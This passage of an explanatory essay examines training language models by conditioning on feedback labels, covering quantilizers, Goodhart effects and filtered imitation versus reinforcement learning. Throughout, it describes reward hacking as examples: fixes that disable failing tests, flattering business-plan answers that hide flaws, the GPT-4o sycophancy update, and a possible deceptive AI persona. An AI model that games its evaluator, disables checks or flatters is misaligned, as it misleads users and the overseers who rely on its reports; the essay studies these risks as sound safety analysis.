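Online training became unstable when the praise pool included comments about conciseness. Answers kept getting shorter and the training loss became erratic. Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which short answers get called concise, training makes such answers more likely, and the next round is shorter still. When they removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer, as they usually do when GRPO trains a model on mathematics.

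Unlike a requested return of 8, "concise" has no fixed meaning. If the reviewer praises whatever looks short in the current batch, the length that counts as concise can keep changing from round to round. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of praise are safe to request repeatedly, much as someone has to choose a target return.

### Can mixed comments add up to pure praise?

The most ambitious argument for written feedback is that it could help a model produce better outputs than those it was trained on. A model asked for a Python function might write some versions that are correct but slow and others that are fast but buggy, but rarely one that is both correct and fast. Luo and colleagues argue that the model could learn "correct" from the first group and "fast" from the second, then combine them when asked for both. They compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing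 on the ocean after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers.

Written feedback could help a lot when good answers are rare. If 20% of answers are correct, 10% are fast and the two qualities are unrelated, only 2% are both. A sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including none that are both, though it will probably include some correct answers and some fast ones. A single score doesn't record which quality an answer had, so it gives the model less to combine.

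However, the theory doesn't guarantee that the combination will work. If the data contains comments like the request for pure praise, the model is interpolating among examples it has seen. If not, the training loss doesn't determine the response, just as it doesn't for a return higher than any in the log. Qualities in reasoning can also conflict, unlike bananas and oceans. For example, a program may be fast because it skips cases that a correct version would have to spend time handling.

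The experiment doesn't settle this. The offline data included a correct answer to every question, and the praise pool consisted of comments that GPT-5-nano had written, so the model had many examples of praised answers. A direct test would be to remove every purely positive comment from the training data and request one. Luo and colleagues report no such test, and the model responded only weakly to "correct" in the mixed requests above, which is a reason for doubt.

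The experiment also left out much of what makes comments informative. GPT-5-nano's instructions for the summary comment allowed only broad descriptions and forbade any mention of where the answer went wrong or how to improve it. Unlike "you forgot to carry the 2", such a comment can serve as a request for any question, but it contains little more than a few ratings written out in words.

### Using the comment to correct the answer

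Several methods from 2026 use specific comments by giving them a different role. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, contrast policies that treat feedback as a goal with their own approach, which treats it as information about what went wrong. Their method, SDPO, has the model write an answer and then shows the same model the feedback. Without writing anything new, the model recalculates how probable each word of its answer should have been. The training signal for a token y_t is

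$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where f is the feedback and y_{<t} is the answer so far. Guidance amplifies the same kind of difference between conditioned and unconditioned predictions, but does so while sampling. SDPO trains the difference into the model, so it needs no feedback at test time.

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model lowers the probability of the few tokens that set the end of the range and leaves most others unchanged. A single score would have rewarded or penalized every token equally.

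On recent competitive programming problems, where the feedback included error messages and failed tests, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. Written feedback explains only part of the difference. Error messages alone gave 39.9%, the model's own successful solutions to the same problem gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. The method also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

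Comments are most useful when every attempt fails. GRPO then learns nothing because all the scores are the same, but each error message may still contain new information. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine programming problems that the original model almost never solved, training on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling and 36% for a long conversation that included the feedback. *MulFeRL* (2026) also uses written feedback to get a training signal from failed answers.

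Song and colleagues have the model revise its answer after reading a critique, then train it to give the revised answer as its first answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange improved the revisions but barely improved first answers, which are what most users see. Their method weights each revised answer by its reward minus the average reward of the *first* answers. Subtracting the average reward of the revised answers would often make every weight zero, leaving nothing to learn from. If 95% of revisions succeed, all the revisions in a group of eight succeed about two thirds of the time, and each reward then equals the average.

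They also tried training the model to predict the critique itself, alongside reinforcement learning. Both methods beat GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Luo and colleagues had found that mathematics accuracy fell from 27% to 9% when predicting comments was the main training task, perhaps partly because the comments were vague.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains a model both to give better first answers and to make better use of feedback. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each phrase of a critique to the words it concerns and adjusts the model at those words. *More Than a Score* (2026) applies written guidance to recommendation systems. Most of these methods still use a score and add comments to it. Song and colleagues, for example, need a reward to decide which revisions the model should imitate.

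### Would it work with comments from people?

Real users write less carefully than a reviewer following a template. Luo and colleagues simulated them by having GPT-5-nano write casual reactions, such as "You are a genius! You have all my respect." Training on these reactions gave 32.8% in mathematics, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style comments under the same settings. That is a small loss for feedback that is much easier to collect. However, GPT-5-nano was given the correct answer, while real users usually don't have it and may praise a confident mistake.

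*From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay et al., 2026) tested feedback from human participants, and its method needed fewer interactions than the methods it was compared against. It used a language model to turn the comments into labels for a reward model, so the result supports collecting written feedback but not conditioning on it. An earlier method, from *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024), reduced feedback further, to a language model's yes-or-no judgment of whether each action was productive. The agent then imitated the actions judged productive.

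The main test of conditioning on free-form comments used one 7-billion-parameter model, simulated feedback, and questions with known answers. The case for comments should be strongest in tasks such as writing or giving advice, where no program can check the result, but comments on these tasks are also the hardest to verify. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained to respond to critiques may also learn to follow wrong ones.

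## Does asking for approval avoid exploiting the evaluator's mistakes?

A reviewer who praises a confident mistake gives it the same label as a correct answer. People often use approval as a *proxy score*, a stand-in for the real goal, because many tasks have no exact check. Optimizing approval directly can go wrong quickly. Lambert describes how OpenAI tuned an update of its GPT-4o model on users' thumbs-up ratings in April 2025. The model began to praise everything and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days.

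A model that imitates approved answers should stay closer to what people or earlier models wrote, and few of those answers exploit the rater's mistakes. But asking for top approval selects for whatever earned it, which can include flattery and well-hidden faults. How much imitation protects against this depends mostly on how rare the requested approval is in the data.

### Ordinary behavior that happens to score well

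In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks (2022) argues for conditioning by comparing two ways to make a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image to maximize the probability a classifier assigns to "cat" produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while a model trained on captioned pictures and given the caption "cat" draws a normal cat. Marks expects a similar difference between agents. If the people in the data never knock over vases, an agent that imitates their highest-scoring runs probably won't either, even if knocking one over doesn't affect the score.

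*Take 13* (Steiner, 2022) applies the argument to ratings of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback optimizes for the highest score available, even if that means exploiting people's biases. Someone using a conditioned model can instead request a high rating that people regularly earn.

Jessica Taylor made this idea precise with the *quantilizer*, an ideal form of filtered imitation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. It imitates everything when q = 1, and as q approaches 0 it always takes the best-scoring action in the data.

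The quantilizer's safety guarantee takes one line to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. The selected actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It drops all other actions. Therefore

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q},$$

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. The same limit holds for any group of actions, including all the harmful ones together.

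Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the software fixes that programmers submit disables a failing test instead of repairing the code, and the reviewer always gives this trick full marks. The limits are:

| What the model imitates | How often it can disable the test, at most |
|---|---|
| All fixes | 1 in 10,000 |
| The top 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The top 1% | 1 in 100 |
| The top 0.01% | Always |

A model that maximized the reviewer's score could also disable the test every time. Imitating the top 10% avoids this even if nobody knows the trick exists.

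The Bayes formula extends the limit to conditioning on any label g. The conditioned probability of a whole output a is D(a)P(g | a)/P(g), which can't exceed D(a)/P(g) because P(g | a) is at most 1. So P(g), the share of the data with the requested label, takes the place of q. If 5% of answers have a rating of 5, requesting a 5 can make a given fault at most 20 times as common. Return coverage, which determines how reliably a request works, also limits how much the request can amplify faults.

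A developer can get a similar limit without training. A comment on *Explained Simply* suggests sampling N actions and taking the best as a simpler substitute for a quantilizer. A harmful action can only be chosen if it appears among the N samples, so it is at most N times as likely as it would be with a single sample.

### Three ways to ask for a high score

Marks distinguishes three versions of the request. The first is for a fixed score that would be good enough. The second is for a top percentile of the scores seen so far, such as the top 5%, which makes the model a quantilizer. The third weights each output in proportion to the exponential of its score, as KL-regularized reinforcement learning does. Marks prefers the percentile and is more nervous about the exponential.

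The difference can be very large. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-billion chance of using an exploit that scores 30β higher than anything else, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The exponential multiplies the exploit's probability by e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, so the best policy under the penalty uses it more than 99.9% of the time. Imitating the top 1% raises its probability to at most one in ten million.

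The exponential depends on how much higher the exploit scores, while a percentile depends only on its rank. Using only rank protects against a very inflated score, but a quantilizer therefore gives no extra weight to an answer that really is far better than the others.

### What has to be true of the evaluator

A limit on the frequency of harm is useful only if the harm itself isn't too costly. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and costs k points on average in the data, then

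$$\text{true performance} \ge \text{average score of the selected actions} - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If each disabled test does 1,000 points of hidden damage, k is 1,000/10,000 = 0.1. Imitating the top 10% then loses at most 1 point to hidden damage, and imitating the top 1% loses at most 10. If imitating the top 1% raises the average score by only 3 points more, its guarantee is worse, because the maximum loss grows by 9 points.

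Taylor proved that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilizing when all we know is that the data's average hidden harm is limited. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) explains the reason in terms of the evaluator's errors. An evaluator can be accurate on average over ordinary behavior and still badly overrate one rare action, because a rare action hardly affects the average. Choosing the highest-scoring action might select that one. A quantilizer spreads its choice over enough ordinary behavior to limit the effect of such an error.

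The guarantee disappears if the evaluator can also underrate actions by any amount. Suppose half of the recorded fixes score slightly higher than the rest but do 1,000 points of hidden damage, while the other half bring 1,000 points of hidden benefit. The damage and benefit average to zero, but imitating the higher-scoring half selects only the damaging fixes. Carey proved that only plain imitation has any guarantee in this case. If the hidden damage has a known maximum but the hidden benefit doesn't, either plain imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee.

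### When a rating of 5 is worse than a rating of 4

The 1/q limit describes the worst case. Russo's proxy formula, applied earlier to luck, gives the average improvement relative to conditioning on the true goal. The formula multiplies discrimination (how much more sharply the label separates the actions) by agreement (the correlation between the two sets of advantages).

To apply it to approval, suppose people ask a model to assess their business plans, and its answers are of three kinds:

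| Kind of answer | Share | True quality | Chance of a 4 or 5 | Chance of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 45% | 0.8 | 80% | 5% |
| Careless | 50% | 0.2 | 5% | 0% |
| Flattering, with the plan's main flaw left out | 5% | 0.1 | 95% | 80% |

Exact conditioning then produces these results, where the last row uses true quality as the chance of success:

| Request | Flattering answers | Average quality | Discrimination | Agreement | Relative improvement |
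|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.47 | – | – | – |
| A rating of 4 or 5 | 11% | 0.69 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| A rating of 5 | 64% | 0.35 | 4.19 | −0.14 | −0.57 |
| True quality | 1% | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking for at least a 4 removes most of the careless answers, so it improves the answers slightly more than conditioning on true quality does, even though it doubles the amount of flattery. Asking for a 5 makes the model worse than it was before, because honest criticism rarely earns a 5.

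The limit holds throughout. About 6% of answers get a 5, so asking for a 5 could make flattery up to 16 times as common, and it makes it 13 times as common. The flattery that started at 5% could therefore become common without exceeding the limit. The limit is most reassuring for exploits that almost nobody uses, but people often flatter each other.

In Russo's example with one reliable lever and 99 volatile ones, chance has the same effect as flattery. Suppose the volatile levers all follow one typical distribution from Russo's range. Random pulls choose the reliable lever 1% of the time. This rises to 1.8% when conditioning on the faithful label and to 3.0% when imitating pulls that returned more than 0.8. With a threshold of 0.99, it falls to 0.2%, because the reliable lever almost never returns that much, while the volatile levers do about 6% of the time.

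### Rare, enormous errors

Suppose an evaluator's score is true quality V plus an error X. Does selecting ever higher scores keep finding better answers? Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{cx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

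With heavy tails, when a sum of several terms is extreme, the usual cause is one enormous term rather than several moderately large ones. Kwa and colleagues proved that if X is heavy-tailed and independent of V, and V has a much lighter tail, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V].$$

If the error has a heavy tail, requesting an extreme score finds answers no better than average. If the error's tail is light enough and true quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers grows without limit as the requested score rises. These results need slightly stronger conditions than the plain definitions of heavy and light tails, but most familiar distributions satisfy them.

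Two imaginary raters show the difference. True quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noisy rater adds an ordinary bell-curve error of the same size to every score. The other rater is exactly right 99% of the time, but in the remaining 1% something inflates the score by at least 1 point, and by more than x points with probability 1/x². The selected answers have these average qualities:

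| Share of answers selected | Noisy rater | Usually exact rater |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.6% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.3% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The rater that is usually exact is the better guide when selection is moderate, but a much worse one when selection is extreme. It would look better in a check on a few hundred typical answers, because most of its errors are small and the large ones are very rare.

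Kwa and colleagues' main results concern KL penalties, which have a related weakness. Raising an exploit's probability from one in a billion to 1% adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence, and a high enough score can make this worthwhile under any fixed penalty. A quantilizer that imitates the top 86% of outputs has about the same KL divergence, but it can't make the exploit even 1.2 times as common. The quantilizer limits the increase in every action's probability, whereas a KL penalty depends on an average over actions and can allow a huge increase in a rare one.

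Two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, showed little sign of heavy tails. Their scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. For one of the models, scores for random token strings were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring strings found only modestly higher scores, in texts that the chat model would essentially never write. These results are mildly reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

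Light tails aren't enough if errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a rater who makes bell-curve errors only on answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated middling answers. They say the average quality of the selected answers approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because the best middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but quality still stops improving, as they conclude. They suspect this kind of dependence explains why earlier work found that optimizing a reward model too hard lowers true quality, even though reward models look light-tailed.

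### How the protection wears away

The 1/q limit applies to one exact selection from a fixed distribution, but many of the methods in earlier sections repeat the selection. Marks discusses a model that requests the top 5% of its last 10,000 runs and finds one exploit by chance. If the exploit always ranks in the top 5% and each round replaces all the data, exact conditioning has this effect:

| Round | Runs with the exploit, out of 10,000 | Share of the top 500 |
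|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 4% |
| 3 | 400 | 80% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 100% |

Each round stays within the limit of 20, but four rounds together allow a factor of 160,000. Marks hopes that novel behavior will spread slowly enough for people to notice and penalize it, and they might have time to do so in the second or third round. Keeping more of the old runs would slow the spread.

Marks also suggests drawing a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human runs. But if no human run contains the exploit and the model still imitates the top 5% of the combined data, the exploit becomes 10 times as common each round instead of 20 times, and takes over after the same number of rounds. To stop it from spreading, human runs would have to make up more than 95% of the data, which would also stop most useful discoveries from spreading.

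Conditioning can become the optimization it was meant to avoid if it is repeated. Exact success conditioning, repeated on fresh data, converges to the best policy for earning its label. If the label is approval, that policy may exploit the evaluator's mistakes. With a noisy evaluator, repeated conditioning might not even maximize average approval. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin et al., 2013) showed that repeatedly refocusing on the top percentage of noisy results optimizes a quantile of the score instead of its average.

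Selecting at every step within a run has a similar effect. Labeling whole runs limits how much the probability of an entire run can rise, but labeling each action limits only the rise per action. If 40% of actions are labeled positive, the probability of a given harmful sequence can rise 2.5-fold per action, or almost 10,000-fold over ten actions. Each action can look ordinary even when no person would carry out the whole sequence. This affects advantage-conditioned robots more than language models trained on graded answers.

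Guidance also weakens the limit. When the label's effect varies between outputs, a guidance weight of w can raise the limit from 1/q to (1/q)^w. With a requested label that covers 10% of the data and a weight of 2, a harmful output could become 100 times as common instead of 10 times. If the requested score doesn't occur in the data, 1/q is infinite, so there is no guarantee.

Finally, the limit applies to the ideal conditioned policy, but a trained network can assign probability to actions nobody took. A commenter on Marks's post argued that even one exploit could suddenly change a model's behavior. If scores normally cluster around 100 and one run gets 10,000, a model might learn to associate high scores with that kind of run. Marks replied that the target comes from the stored runs, and that a model that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 top runs badly. This is a good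 answer for an ideal model with a percentile label, but it is less convincing for a numerical request near 10,000, where the exploit may be the network's only example.

A model that learns poorly can also be safer by accident. If it ignores its label, it is only as likely to exploit the evaluator's mistakes as the behavior it imitates, but it also won't improve on that behavior.

### Is the imitated behavior safe in the first place?

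The argument for quantilizers assumes a trusted source of behavior. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers using a language model as that source, prompting it to write as a good person carrying out a task. The model might instead write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Stricter selection makes unusual authors more likely, such as a deceptive AI posing as a capable and well-meaning biologist.

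Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Finding the best of 1,000 samples also takes 1,000 times as much computing as writing one, and provides about 10 bits of selection. One respondent points out that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than direct optimizers, not safer than the model they select from. The respondent considers unsafe training data a bigger problem than the selection, and suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to reduce the computing needed.

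Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) disagree more sharply. One favors conditioning because, unlike reinforcement learning, it keeps a model's outputs weighted by how likely they are in the real world. Another replies that it is "kind of magical thinking" to believe that imitating chosen human demonstrations instead of internet text loses a safety property, and sees the main danger as selecting an AI for actions that lead to high reward. Steiner similarly concedes that the problem lies with the policies that get the highest scores, whether conditioning or reinforcement learning finds them.

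Conditioning doesn't remove the incentive to please the evaluator, as critics point out. But the 1/q limit is still a real difference, because it depends only on how common an action was and how selective the request is. The limit helps most when a developer wants moderately better behavior from a mostly trustworthy source. If a system is meant to do far better than anyone in its data, q has to be so small, or so many rounds are needed, that the limit gives little protection.

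Another commenter in the same discussion gives a different reason to prefer imitation. Suppose a developer trains one model to pass a detector that checks its internal activity for signs of lying, then trains a second model only to imitate the first one's answers. Even if the two models give identical answers, the commenter expects the detector to rate the first as more truthful, because that model was trained to get that rating. The second model wasn't, so the detector's readings of it might be easier to trust. But imitating the answers doesn't correct any faults in them.

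### What happened when the reward was wrong

Carey tested filtered imitation in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. People supplied the demonstrations. The program ranked them by the flawed reward and imitated the top fraction.

| Task | Demonstrations | Flawed reward | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley to a finish line | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
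| Hopping forward on one leg | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | 380 | Game score, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

In all three tasks, the reinforcement learner scored high on the flawed reward but poorly on the true one. Filtered imitation did better on the true reward, but it didn't always improve on copying all the demonstrations. For the hopping robot, selecting the top 1% improved substantially on copying them all, while less strict selection made little difference. In the other two tasks, filtered imitation did somewhat worse than copying them all.

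The theory doesn't explain this pattern well. Of the three tasks, only pinball met the guarantee's conditions, because its hidden part was always a penalty. Yet selection helped only the hopping robot. The study shows that imitation can avoid exploits that direct optimization finds, but it provides much less evidence that selecting by a flawed score is better than ignoring it.

A harder test would give conditioning and reinforcement learning the same imperfect reward model and the same amount of fresh data, then compare true quality at equal scores. Marks proposed a similar test in 2022, based on an experiment in which optimizing against a fixed reward model produced summaries that people disliked. Luo and colleagues' comparison with GRPO has some of these features, but GRPO's accuracy didn't fall, so there was little exploitation for conditioning to prevent.
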